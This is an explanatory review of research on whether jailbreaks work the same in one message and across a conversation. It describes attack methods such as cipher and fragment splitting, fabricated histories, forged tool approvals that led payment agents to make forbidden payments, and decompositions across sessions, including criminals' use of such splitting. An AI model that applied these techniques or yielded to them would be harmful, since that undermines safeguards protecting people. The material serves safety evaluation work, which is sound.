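# Do jailbreaks written for one message keep working when spread across a conversation?

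## What is the difference between a single-turn and a multi-turn jailbreak?

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what its safety rules forbid. A single-turn attack delivers the whole jailbreak in one message, while a multi-turn attack spreads it over several messages in one conversation. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. *SafeDialBench* (2025), a collection of test dialogues for model safety, describes a single-turn attack as an isolated event that has to get past the safeguards within one prompt, and a multi-turn attack as one that builds up a harmful context as it goes.

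On a chat screen the two look very different. What the model receives differs less.

### What the model receives

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the reply at turn t as a function of the new message and everything that came before it:

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

M is the target model, the one under attack. At turn t, the user sends message qₜ and the model gives reply rₜ. The history Hₜ₋₁ holds every earlier message and its reply. After each turn, the new pair joins the history, so Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ {(qₜ, rₜ)}. At the first turn the history is empty, so the model receives only a single message. By the third turn, the model bases its answer on the two earlier messages, its replies to them, and the new message.

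The model does not store earlier turns, so a program has to supply them again each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, explains that the interface keeps no record of the conversation by default and that the developer's program sends the full history with each request. The guide's example is a list of three messages: the user greets Claude, Claude greets the user, and the user asks for a description of language models. Software then joins the messages into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and inserts special markers to show who said what. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, shows two chat models that share the same base model but expect different markers, and warns that the wrong ones make performance drastically worse.

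A conversation reaches the model as one long text with speaker labels. An attacker could put all of their own words from the conversation into a single message. The two versions might still differ in their speaker labels, in whether they include the model's own replies, in whether the attacker can react to those replies, and in what a filter can check at each moment.

In a single-turn jailbreak, all the text is labeled as the user's, while in a multi-turn jailbreak some of it is labeled as the assistant's. The labels themselves seem to have an effect. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that the same content succeeded far more often as a simulated dialogue with alternating speakers than as one plain sequence. The model's replies also add text that the attacker did not write and cannot fully predict. A reply may be a useful partial answer or a flat refusal, and either one becomes part of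 the input for the model's next reply.

*DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday safety decisions, gives a harmless example of how much an earlier message can change a model's answer. In one case, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the user has earlier given the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres. The final request, the images and the assistant's previous replies are the same in both versions. Over 60 such pairs, GPT-6 Sol supported the user's plan in 17.2% of trials when the earlier message implied a danger and in 85.0% when it did not. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 3.3% and 73.3%. Models should respond to earlier messages in this way, but it means that a developer who tested only the last message would learn little about the answer a user gets at the end of a conversation.

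A filter is a separate system that checks messages or replies and can block them. Some filters read only the newest message, so they may have less information than the model does. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety systems that inspect a single turn, a whole session, or several linked sessions.

### One request in four formats

Suppose a bookshop's chatbot has a rule against giving away the ending of a detective novel, and a customer wants to know who the murderer is.

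In the single-turn format, the customer sends one message that asks who the suspects are, where each was on the night of the murder, and which of them did it. The chatbot either names the murderer or does not.

In a scripted conversation, the customer writes the same three questions beforehand and sends them one at a time, waiting for an answer to each. The chatbot's replies enter the history but can't change what the customer sends next. Researchers like this format because they can reuse a script on many models. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) counts SafeDialBench and a collection of jailbreaks by human testers among such fixed test sets, and notes that conversations with static test cases can become incoherent. For example, if the chatbot has just declined to discuss alibis, a scripted follow-up about the butler's alibi makes little sense.

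With a fabricated history, the customer's program sends the first two questions with answers the customer wrote, followed by the new question about the murderer. Ordinary developer interfaces allow this, and Anthropic states that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, trace the weakness to systems that trust whatever history the user's software supplies, and propose that providers store the history on their own servers or sign it cryptographically. Researchers disagree on whether this format is multi-turn. Li and colleagues require at least two real queries with real replies, or several coordinated conversations, and exclude invented dialogues inside a single prompt. It is probably best to treat the fabricated history as a separate case, because it is labeled as a conversation but the attacker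 gets no chance to react and the target model contributes nothing before its final reply.

In an adaptive conversation, the customer asks about the suspects and reads the reply before deciding what to send next. If the chatbot talks freely about alibis, the customer continues. If it declines, the customer rewords the question or tries a different approach. Gradual escalation, which starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps, is often adaptive. In practice, adaptive and scripted attacks are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Of the five published attacks that Zhang and colleagues compare, three plan their messages in advance and two write each message based on the conversation so far, but all five can revise a message that fails, so strictly speaking none of them is fully scripted.

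### Who counts a success, and out of what

Comparing these formats requires a judge, the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as a successful jailbreak. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function that takes the reply and the original harmful request and returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The attack success rate is the share of ones, but papers use different denominators to calculate it.

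Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Jigsaw Puzzles*, report both common versions of the success rate. They made five attempts at each of 189 harmful questions. Against GPT-4o, 66.81% of attempts succeeded, but 89.42% of questions had at least one success. Comparing one paper's per-attempt rate with another's per-question rate could therefore show a gap of more than 20 points even if the attacks were equally effective.

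The chance of at least one success rises quickly with more attempts. An attack that succeeds with probability p on each try succeeds at least once in K independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which is about 98% when p = 1% and K = 392. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because one published method drew that many replies for each request, while the method it was compared with drew one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%. The same problem arises with conversations, because an adaptive attacker who may retry and start again also draws many replies. A difference in success rates is good evidence about the effect of format only if both sides have the same attack budget, meaning the number of turns, retries and restarts an attacker may use.

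Researchers also use different standards to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, labelled replies by hand and counted any apparent attempt to answer the harmful question as a success, whether or not the result was harmful. They set ambiguous replies aside and recorded separately whether the model had understood the question. Yang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, an automated safety classifier, and checked it against human judgement on a small sample.

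Even a judge with a clear standard makes mistakes, and these can produce a difference where none exists. If α is the true success rate, a judge will on average report

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which attacks on two models truly succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each model. The measured rates still come out at 46% and 60%. The 60% corresponds to a judge that recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 30% of failures. The same distortion can arise between two attack methods on one model, so it could arise between two formats if replies at the end of a conversation are harder to judge than replies to a single message.

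For these reasons, a success rate means little without the conditions under which it was measured. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists each attack result with its target model, judge, access assumptions and number of attempts where the source gave them. It avoids numerical comparisons between papers whose protocols differed in ways that changed what the number measured.

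### Two meanings of "carries over"

Researchers can best avoid these problems with a matched comparison, sending the same content to the same model in both formats. Gibbs and colleagues wrote each attack once, then sent it either whole or split across several messages, with the model's real replies in between. *M2S* (2025) does the reverse, rewriting jailbreak conversations as single messages.

A matched comparison can show whether the two formats have equal success rates on average, and whether the same individual attacks succeed in both. The invented figures below, for 100 attacks each sent to a model in both formats, show how the two answers can differ.

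| | Succeeds as a conversation | Fails as a conversation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds as one message | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Fails as one message | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Of 100 attacks, 30 work as one message and 30 work as a conversation, so both formats have the same success rate. But only 10 attacks work in both. If success in one format were unrelated to success in the other, we would expect about 9 (30% of 30) to work in both by chance. A developer who found and blocked all 30 single-message attacks would still face 20 that work as conversations.

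Gibbs and colleagues found similar overall success rates across eight models from 2023 and 2024, at 21.0% for single messages and 24.1% for conversations. But of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, half failed in the other: 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single message.

Some of that mismatch may be noise. Models' replies usually involve some randomness, so an attack that works half the time will give different results in two identical runs half the time. Gibbs and colleagues ran each prompt once and acknowledge that random variation could affect the size of the effect, though they doubt it explains all of it. A stronger study would run each prompt several times in each format to test whether results differ more between formats than within one.

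Averages can also mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting a general difference between the two formats when only one kind of attack differs. *APort Vault* (2026) tested attacks on AI agents that authorise payments. One family of attacks succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. None of the other six families succeeded more than 13 times in either format, most of them out of more than a thousand attempts. The setting is narrow, and success meant that a payment went through, but pooling the results would have made multi-turn attacks look more effective in general when the advantage came from one family.

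### Why developers care

Much of model safety training and testing was developed around single messages. Yang and colleagues describe safety training as adding pairs of a harmful query and a refusal, each of which is a single turn. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) finds that most safety evaluations still use individual harmful prompts, and *AMT-X* (2026) lists three of the best-known test sets, HarmBench, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, as fixed single-turn collections. Relying on single-turn tests is harmless if jailbreaks and refusals carry over between formats, but otherwise a good score may be a poor guide to a model's safety in a long conversation.

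Scores on the two kinds of test are related, but one can't replace the other. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), model rankings on the single-turn and multi-turn tracks had a correlation of 0.73. But DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third on the single-turn track to eighth on the multi-turn track, while GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first. The two tracks used different questions, so this is not a matched comparison.

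Large developers have started to test conversations too. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports results on conversations that represent difficult examples from real use. The company introduced this test after its models had nearly reached the maximum score on an older one. Anthropic reports single-turn and multi-turn results separately. In its September 2026 system card, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn tests.

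## Does a jailbreak still work when the same text is divided over several messages?

A jailbreak often still works when its text is divided over several messages, but results have differed so widely between models that an average is not very informative. The two closest tests date from 2024. Gibbs and colleagues found nearly equal success rates across eight models whether the text was sent in one message or several. Yang and colleagues found that dividing a request made their attack about six times as likely to succeed on GPT-4o. It made almost no difference on GPT-4, where the attack succeeded nine times in ten either way. Developers have since released successors to every model in both studies, so the results show that format can matter but are not estimates for the models people use in late 2026.

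### Disguised requests, whole and in pieces

To compare the formats fairly, Gibbs and colleagues needed an attack they could split up without rewriting, so they chose a word-substitution cipher. The user gives the model a list of code words and then makes a request in code. For example, a customer of the bookshop chatbot could say that "gardener" stands for "murderer" and then ask who the gardener is. The single-turn version puts the list and the coded request in one message, while the multi-turn version gives each code word its own message and puts the coded request last. In the example the team printed in full, the multi-turn version took twelve messages.

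The team generated 4,136 such prompts from a public list of harmful requests. They tested a sample on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and labeled the 382 resulting observations by hand. They left out undisguised requests because these hardly ever succeeded in early trials. That was sensible, since a request that fails in every format can't reveal a difference between formats, but it means the results apply only to disguised requests.

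Attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time when sent whole and 24.1% when sent in pieces, a difference of about 12 successes over 382 observations that could easily be due to chance. The differences in which attacks worked seem more striking. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of successful attacks worked only in pieces and 8.3% worked only whole. On GPT-3.5, 33.3% worked only whole and none worked only in pieces.

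### How much of the mismatch could be chance

Gibbs and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so some of this mismatch would appear even if format had no effect. A little algebra that is not in their paper gives an estimate of how much.

Suppose that a prompt succeeds with probability p each time, whatever the format. Two tries then give exactly one success with probability 2p(1 − p), and at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which equals p(2 − p). Among prompts that succeed at all, the share that succeeds in only one format is

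2p(1 − p) / p(2 − p) = 2(1 − p) / (2 − p)

At p = 2/3 this comes to 50%, which equals the total for Opus (41.7% plus 8.3%). It is 67% at p = 1/2 and 18% at p = 0.9.

The value p = 2/3 is compatible with only 21% to 24% of attacks succeeding, because some prompts must have worked fairly reliably and others hardly ever. If every prompt had a 22% chance, the formula would give a mismatch of 88%, well above the 50% that Gibbs and colleagues give as their highest. Suppose instead that two thirds of the prompts never work and the rest work two thirds of the time. The overall success rate is then 22% and the mismatch is 50%, even if format has no effect. Format may still have mattered for Opus, but the 50% total is not evidence that it did.

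The direction of the mismatch is better evidence. By chance alone, attacks that succeed in only one format should split about equally between the two. On Opus, five times as many succeeded only in the conversation as only in the single message. The strength of this evidence depends on the counts, but the paper gives only percentages. The smallest counts that fit are 5 and 1 out of 12 successful attacks, and the next smallest are 10 and 2 out of 24. Either is plausible, since the study averaged about 48 observations per model.

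The Opus result is weak evidence if the split was 5 to 1 and fairly good evidence if it was 10 to 2. A fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 in about 22% of six-toss runs, but one at least as uneven as 10 to 2 in only 4% of twelve-toss runs. Readers would have to work out the actual counts from the labelled data, which the team released. Even a 10 to 2 split calls for some caution, because Opus was one of eight models, and at least one of eight would show a 4% result by chance more than a quarter of the time.

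The GPT-3.5 result has the same problem. If GPT-3.5 also had 12 successful attacks, four worked only as a single message and none worked only when divided over several. Four coin flips would all land the same way one time in eight. Gibbs and colleagues doubt that chance explains all the differences, because several models show a clear difference in one direction or the other, but counts this small would not settle the question.

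### Following the request is part of the attack

One plausible reason that splitting a coded request might have opposite effects on a weak model and a strong one is that the request only works if the model can decode it, and decoding is harder when the key arrives in a dozen pieces. By Gibbs and colleagues' labels, GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of requests sent in one message and 16.7% of those sent in pieces, while Opus understood 93.5% and 87.1%. Six of the eight models understood less when requests came in pieces, all except GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. The unweighted average across all eight fell from 66.6% to 60.1%.

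Dividing the text may therefore make a request harder for the model to follow but also make the model less likely to refuse it, and these effects would partly cancel. When Gibbs and colleagues counted only the requests that a model had understood, the success rate was 28.7% in one message and 36.1% in pieces. That is a gap of about 7 percentage points, up from about 3 when all requests were counted.

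This adjusted comparison also has weaknesses. The labelling rules counted every refusal as a sign of understanding, although a model could refuse an odd-looking message without decoding it. A model also understood different sets of requests in the two formats. If the divided requests it understood were mainly the simpler ones, the success rate could rise even though the model was no more willing to help. The team therefore looked at requests that the model had understood in both formats. Where the results still differed, it was mostly because the attack worked only as a conversation. This is their best evidence that division weakens refusal, though it rests on fewer cases than the totals do.

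Most of the gap also came from prompts that required the model to answer in a simple letter-shifting code. Among understood requests, these prompts succeeded 38.6% of the time in one message and 54.1% in pieces. Prompts that allowed a plain English answer succeeded 22.9% of the time in one message and 26.7% in pieces, so the study found little difference between the formats for attacks seeking a readable reply.

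Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) later expanded their test in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*. They prepared each of the 4,136 harmful instructions in English cipher, Welsh and Tamil, both whole and in pieces, for a total of 24,816 inputs. They tested the same eight models and again found that dividing a text changed how safely models responded. They also proposed a formal standard for a set of input pairs, where the two inputs in each pair mean the same thing but differ in structure. A model meets the standard if a safe reply to one input in a pair guarantees a safe reply to the other.

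The standard is useful as a goal but hard to use as a measurement, because randomness alone can break a guarantee. Broomfield and colleagues also counted any reply scoring above zero on an automatic 0-to-1 scale as a success, so weak or partial help counted as much as a full answer.

### The same fragments sent to five models

Yang and colleagues tested a simpler disguise in a larger experiment. Their method, Jigsaw Puzzles, splits a harmful question around its sensitive words and then splits those words in two, so that no message contains a word that might trigger a safeguard. The bookshop customer might send "mur" and "derer" as separate messages. The attacker first explains that a question will arrive in parts and how the model should answer it, then sends the fragments one at a time, and finally asks for the answer.

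The team delivered the fragments in three ways: all in one message, in a fabricated conversation history with replies collected from earlier runs, and in a real conversation. As a control, they sent the opening instructions and then the whole question in the next message. They also asked each question with no attack. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Target model | Plain question | Instructions, then undivided question | Fragments in one message | Fragments in a fabricated history | Fragments in a real conversation |
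|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 6.6 | 10.9 | 17.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4 | 0.9 | 91.6 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 93.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.0 | 61.6 | 38.5 | 89.1 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0 | 37.8 | 35.1 | 44.5 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.6 | 27.7 | 87.9 | 86.9 | 86.9 |

On GPT-4, the attack worked almost equally well in one message and across several, but splitting the question into fragments contributed little to its success. In the control, which kept the question in one piece, the opening instructions raised the success rate from 0.9% to 91.6%, so fragments or extra messages could add very little.

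With Llama 3.1 70B, dividing the question into fragments within one message raised the success rate from 27.7% to 87.9%, and spreading the fragments over a conversation raised it no further. GPT-4o resisted both the undivided question and the fragments in one message. It failed most of the time only when the fragments arrived one by one in a real conversation. Testing either model alone would therefore have given a misleading picture of how much the format matters.

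Chance is much less of a concern here than in the earlier study. Yang and colleagues made 945 attempts per model and format, and repeated the whole experiment three times. The 56-point gap on GPT-4o is far too large to be noise. They think the single message succeeded less often because sending the fragments together tends to trigger the model's safeguards.

The one-message version needs slightly different instructions from the multi-message version, because the model no longer has to wait for a signal before it answers. This difference seems unlikely to explain most of the gap on GPT-4o, but the experiment can't rule that out.

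The figures for GPT-4o-mini are less trustworthy. Yang and colleagues compared their automated judge's verdicts with the combined verdict of a human and a second model. Agreement was 0.83 for replies from GPT-4o but only 0.55 for replies from GPT-4o-mini, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o-mini sometimes answered only part of the question, and the judge tended to count such replies as successes.

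On GPT-4o, fragments in a fabricated history succeeded 17.6% of the time, far less than in a real conversation. This is hard to explain, because the model should receive much the same input in both cases. It is even harder to explain given a further test, in which a fabricated reply raised success. In real conversations, GPT-4o sometimes refused after the last fragment, before the user had asked for an answer. When Yang and colleagues replaced that refusal with a harmless line in the model's name and continued, success on GPT-4o rose from 66.8% to 86.3%. On the other four models, it changed by about two points or less.

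So a history that was genuine except for one line worked far better than one the attacker had supplied in full. The paper does not explain the difference, but one possible reason is that GPT-4o saw all the fragments of the fabricated history at once, much as in the one-message version. Yang and colleagues describe that history as a single input laid out like a dialogue, so GPT-4o may have received it as one block of text from the user.

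### When the model cannot put the pieces together

Splitting a request into smaller pieces does not always help the attacker. When Yang and colleagues sent each question one word at a time, Gemini 1.5 Pro produced a harmful answer in 28.2% of attempts, compared with 37.8% when they sent the question whole. On GPT-4o, sending one word at a time succeeded in 41.9% of attempts, compared with 66.8% for the standard method. With so many messages, the models sometimes answered only part of the question or failed to put the parts together.

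GPT-4o-mini had similar trouble when the team split the sensitive words in two instead of just isolating them. The jailbreak's success rate per attempt rose slightly, from 84.7% to 86.6%, but the share of questions with at least one success fell from 97.9% to 95.8%. In many of the failures, the model put the fragments together incorrectly and gave an irrelevant answer.

Another test separates reassembly from refusal more clearly. The standard instructions forbid the model to write out the reassembled question. When Yang and colleagues removed that rule, success on GPT-4o fell by 34 percentage points, to about 32%, because the complete question then appeared in the conversation and the model refused it. On GPT-4o-mini, success rose by about 2 points, apparently because writing out the question helped the model understand it.

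Models have this difficulty with harmless work too. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) divided the instructions for ordinary tasks into parts and revealed them over several messages. Average performance fell by 30% to 40%. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put the same parts together in one message, so the division had not removed any essential information. Performance fell about as much for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 as for much smaller models, and letting models reason for longer before answering did not solve the problem.

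The tasks differ from a jigsaw attack, which at least warns the model that more parts are coming. Still, the finding suggests that when a divided jailbreak fails, the model may have lost track of a request it would otherwise have answered. A developer who takes such a failure for a refusal could find that the next model answers, if it is better at keeping track.

### Tests on newer models

The two matched comparisons include no models newer than 2024. Several newer studies compare single messages with conversations on models from 2025 and 2026, but each also changes something besides the format.

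*APort Vault*, the test of agents that authorise payments, took attacks that people had written for a public contest and replayed them on 14 current models, either as the full series of messages or as the last message alone. The two versions differ in content, because the second leaves out the earlier messages. Of 2,809 attacks on the levels where some payees were forbidden, 73 worked on at least one model as a full series, and 10 did as a last message alone.

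Only one family of attacks clearly worked better in a conversation, and nearly all its successes came from 103 attacks in which the attacker pasted in a forged result to make it seem that the agent's own checking tool had already approved the payee. These attacks led to a forbidden payment in 111 of 1,441 runs with the full series of messages, compared with 1 of 532 with the last message alone. The second total may be smaller because many of these attacks put the forged result in an earlier message, so their single-message versions never contained it. Seven of the 14 models made at least one such payment, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other seven, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, made none.

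Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, tested the same harmful goals in a single message and in a conversation, but with different text. In the conversations, another model played a user who pursued the goal step by step and reacted to each reply. The harm score rose from 0% in one message to 14.4% in conversation on GPT-5-mini, from 0.8% to 42.4% on Qwen3-4B, and from 9.9% to 86.4% on Llama 3.1 8B.

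These differences are large, and GPT-5-mini was vulnerable in conversation even though it had resisted the single messages. But the simulated user asked different questions from those in the single message and could adapt. Guo and colleagues also selected or rewrote their scenarios so that each naturally needed at least three stages of work, which favours the conversation. The comparison shows that a determined user gets further in a conversation, but not how much of this is due to dividing the text.

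*MultiBreak* (2026) has a similar limitation because it used the same harmful goals in both formats but took its single-turn prompts from a separate attack generator. It reports that six-turn conversations raised success by as much as 44.8% in the five categories of harm where the single-turn prompts had done worst. Some of those single-turn scores were probably low by chance, so they were likely to rise on a second test in either format.

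Scripted attacks have been tested on somewhat newer models. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a series of messages without seeing any of the target's replies. The last message, read in context, had to call for the same answer as the original harmful request. The method succeeded on the first attempt for an average of 80.1% of requests across three target models, and did better than every single-turn attack they tried. The full set of targets included GPT-4.1-mini and the open-weight GPT-oss-20B. A conversation can therefore work well as an attack without adapting to the target's replies. But the attacker model was trained by reinforcement learning to write effective conversations, so its advantage over other methods reflects that training as well as the multi-turn format.

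The best statistics come from a study that didn't test a one-message version of its attack. In *One Word at a Time*, Arif, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with an attack that collects several one-word answers about a forbidden subject before asking for the full explanation. In its plain form, where the model supplies every word itself, the attack tended to succeed less often on larger models. It succeeded on 68.3% of requests with Qwen-2.5-3B and 14.0% with Qwen-2.5-72B. But the rate was only 10.8% with Llama-3.2-3B, which is also a small model, and it fell only from 59.6% to 51.4% between the smallest and largest Qwen-3 models.

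Attackers who control the software around a model can insert the one-word answers themselves and also write the opening of the model's final reply. On Qwen-2.5-72B this combination succeeded on 76.4% of requests, while writing the opening alone succeeded on 44.2%. Arif and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 520 requests by taking those where only one method succeeded and testing whether either method was favoured. The count of one-format successes on Opus follows the same logic, but this sample was large enough to give an answer. Adding the one-word turns helped on 16 of the 21 models, and on 14 of them the gain was too large to attribute to chance, even after correcting for running 21 tests.

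That is good evidence that earlier turns can strengthen an attack, at least on open-weight models. It doesn't show whether the same words in a single message would have strengthened it as much.

### Requests that no conversation contains

In a jigsaw attack, the target model puts the parts together, so anyone who reads the whole conversation can see the full request. Decomposition can go further if the attacker combines the answers instead. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an attacker who divides a task into questions that look harmless, asks the target model each one, and uses the collected answers to complete the task. The bookshop customer could ask about the butler's alibi one day, the cook's on another and the nephew's on a third, then work out alone who the murderer is.

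The attacker needs no trick to get past a refusal, because the model ought to answer each question. The attack also has no obvious one-message equivalent, because putting the questions side by side would reveal the pattern the attacker wanted to hide, and the final assembly happens outside the target model.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) makes this precise for requests that come from accounts a provider can't connect. A task qualifies only if the service refuses a direct request for it, the attacker's own weaker model can't complete it alone, and that weaker model can divide it into two or more requests that a filter should allow when it sees each one separately. If I is the set of operations that the task needs, and Cap(Bₜ) is the set that a full answer to request Bₜ supplies, the attack succeeds in principle when

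I ⊆ Cap(B₁) ∪ Cap(B₂) ∪ … ∪ Cap(Bₙ)

although no single Cap(Bₜ) contains all of I. The paper separates this from success in practice, which requires every answer to pass its own checks and the assembled result to work. The distinction matters because the difficulty of putting the pieces together has not gone away; it has moved from the target model to the attacker.

How much an attacker gains by splitting up a request seems to depend on the subject. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* found that decomposition had a modest advantage over asking directly on cybersecurity questions and a larger one on biology questions. For agents, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) provides 253 harmful tasks, each divided by a program into three to nine steps, with an average of six. The program separates what makes a step capable of harm from the details that would make it harmful, so that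 no step contains both. Three safety classifiers then judged each step on its own to check that it looked harmless.

Some attackers spread the parts over separate conversations, or sessions. Li and colleagues treat this as a separate type of attack and conclude that reliable detection requires linking sessions, since each session alone may contain too little evidence. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) similarly points out that defences that track a conversation as it develops have no shared history to use when the parts are in different sessions.

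Results from a related attack suggest that fragments can still be hard to use when the target model has to assemble them. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. *Divide and Inject* (2026) tested a version that scatters fragments of the instructions through a long context. GPT-5.6 Luna never carried out the instructions. In a GitHub setting, GPT-5.1 did so in 11.1% of tests and Gemma-4-31B in 40.7%, but neither did so in the email or Slack settings. These averages come from few cases, and they don't mean that the models were safe from injection in general. Another attack in the same paper, found by automated search, succeeded 65.8% of the time on GPT-5.1.

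Criminals already divide their work this way. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on prompt logs that the security firm Cisco Talos recovered from attackers' machines. The attackers used coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and split projects across sessions and files so that no single request looked harmful. Talos found no elaborate codes or disguises. One toolkit divided the work among more than a dozen agents with different roles, none of which had the full objective.

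The logs are evidence that the method works in practice, but not that it was always necessary. Many of the same attackers claimed to own the systems they were attacking, and the model often accepted this without checking further. When a model refused, some attackers switched to another one. In one case Mascellino describes, an operator abandoned a model with safeguards halfway through an operation and finished with an uncensored one.

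## Does a jailbreak conversation still work when packed into one message?

A jailbreak written as a conversation usually still works when the attacker packs all its messages into one. In the main experiment on this question, packing raised the success rate on some models and lowered it on others, and the average gain was less than two points. The experiment's better-known figure, a gain of up to 17.5 points, compares the best of three packed versions with only one run of the conversation.

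### One conversation, three layouts

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Shot is Enough*, also titled *M2S* ("multi-turn to single-turn"). They took 537 jailbreak conversations by professional testers and copied the attacker's messages, in order, into a single message, using three layouts: a bulleted list, a numbered list and a code-like structure. In the bookshop example, the customer would send all three questions as one list. The packed messages averaged 1,096 tokens, compared with 2,732 for the original conversations, which also included the model's replies.

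GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful), and a score of at least 0.25 counted as a success. The team chose this cutoff because it best matched two human experts' verdicts. The table shows the percentage of the 537 conversations that succeeded in each version.

| Target model | Original conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code-like structure | Best of the three layouts |
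|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 81.4 | 68.2 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5 | 83.2 | 87.3 | 88.6 | 95.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 59.2 | 70.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 95.9 |

Of the 12 combinations of model and layout, six scored higher than the original conversation and six lower. The average gain was 1.8 points. Because the team ran each version only once, gaps of up to about five points could be due to chance. By that standard, packing clearly helped the attacker in all three layouts on Mistral 7B and in two of the three on GPT-4o. It clearly hurt the attacker with the code-like structure on Llama 3 70B and the bulleted list on GPT-4o-mini.

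The two lists' success rates differ by 13 points on GPT-4o, which is strange because the lists contain the same messages and differ mainly in whether the items have bullets or numbers. On the other three models, the gap was about four points or less. If such a small change can move the success rate by 13 points, a similar gap between a list and a conversation may have little to do with spreading the messages across a conversation. Otherwise, something went wrong in one of the two runs. Running each list again would have helped to settle this.

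### Where the 17.5 points come from

The main reported gain is on GPT-4o, where packed messages scored 89.0% and the original conversations scored 71.5%. To get the 89.0%, Ha and colleagues took the highest score among the three layouts for each conversation, so the attacker in effect had three tries with a packed message and one with the conversation.

If the three layouts succeeded or failed independently of each other, the chance of at least one success would be

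1 − (0.186 × 0.318 × 0.142) = 0.992

or about 99%. The observed 89.0% is well below that and only 3.2 points above the code-like structure alone, so the layouts mostly succeed on the same requests. About 11% of requests failed in all three layouts, where independence would predict less than 1%.

On GPT-4o, most of the gain came from one good layout. On Llama 3 70B, each of the three layouts did worse than the conversation, but taking the best result of the three for each attack did 3.6 points better. The team found the same pattern when it tested the packed messages on Llama Guard 3, a filter.

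A fair test would compare the best of three layouts with the best of three runs of the original conversation. Ha and colleagues did not run the conversation three times, but a simple model gives a rough idea of what they might have found. The model assumes that some requests never succeed and that each try on the others succeeds with a fixed probability. On GPT-4o, the three layouts averaged a 78.5% success rate, and at least one of them worked for 89.0% of requests. The model fits these figures if about 89% of requests can succeed and each try on those works 88% of the time.

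The conversation's lower rate of 71.5% could then have two causes. It might work on the same 89% of requests but less reliably. Three runs would then reach about 88%, and the gain from packing would almost disappear. Or it might be just as reliable but work on fewer requests. Three runs would then reach about 81%, and packing would still be 8 points ahead. Both estimates may be too high, because three runs of the same text are probably more likely to all fail on a request than three different layouts are. But repeated runs can make a large difference on this model, as they did for Yang and colleagues' jigsaw attack.

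Ha and colleagues acknowledge that the best-of-three result is an upper bound, since a real attacker may not be able to try every layout. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026), a co-author of the original paper, nevertheless cites the gain of up to 17.5 points without mentioning how it was calculated.

### Two more collections of conversations

The team repeated the test on 300 conversations from CoSafe, a dataset in which later questions refer back to earlier ones, and on 600 longer conversations from the ATTACK_600 dataset. Across the four models, a single layout gained an average of 2.6 points on CoSafe and 5.9 points on ATTACK_600.

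In both new collections, the code-like structure did better than the conversation on every model, by 3.4 to 12.3 points. Results on the first 537 conversations were less consistent. There, the code-like structure was Llama 3 70B's worst layout, 7.8 points below the conversation. In the new collections it was that model's best, 8.0 and 7.9 points above the conversation, so the earlier result looks less like a general resistance to packing. On GPT-4o, both lists did worse than the conversation in both collections, and the two lists were never more than about a point apart.

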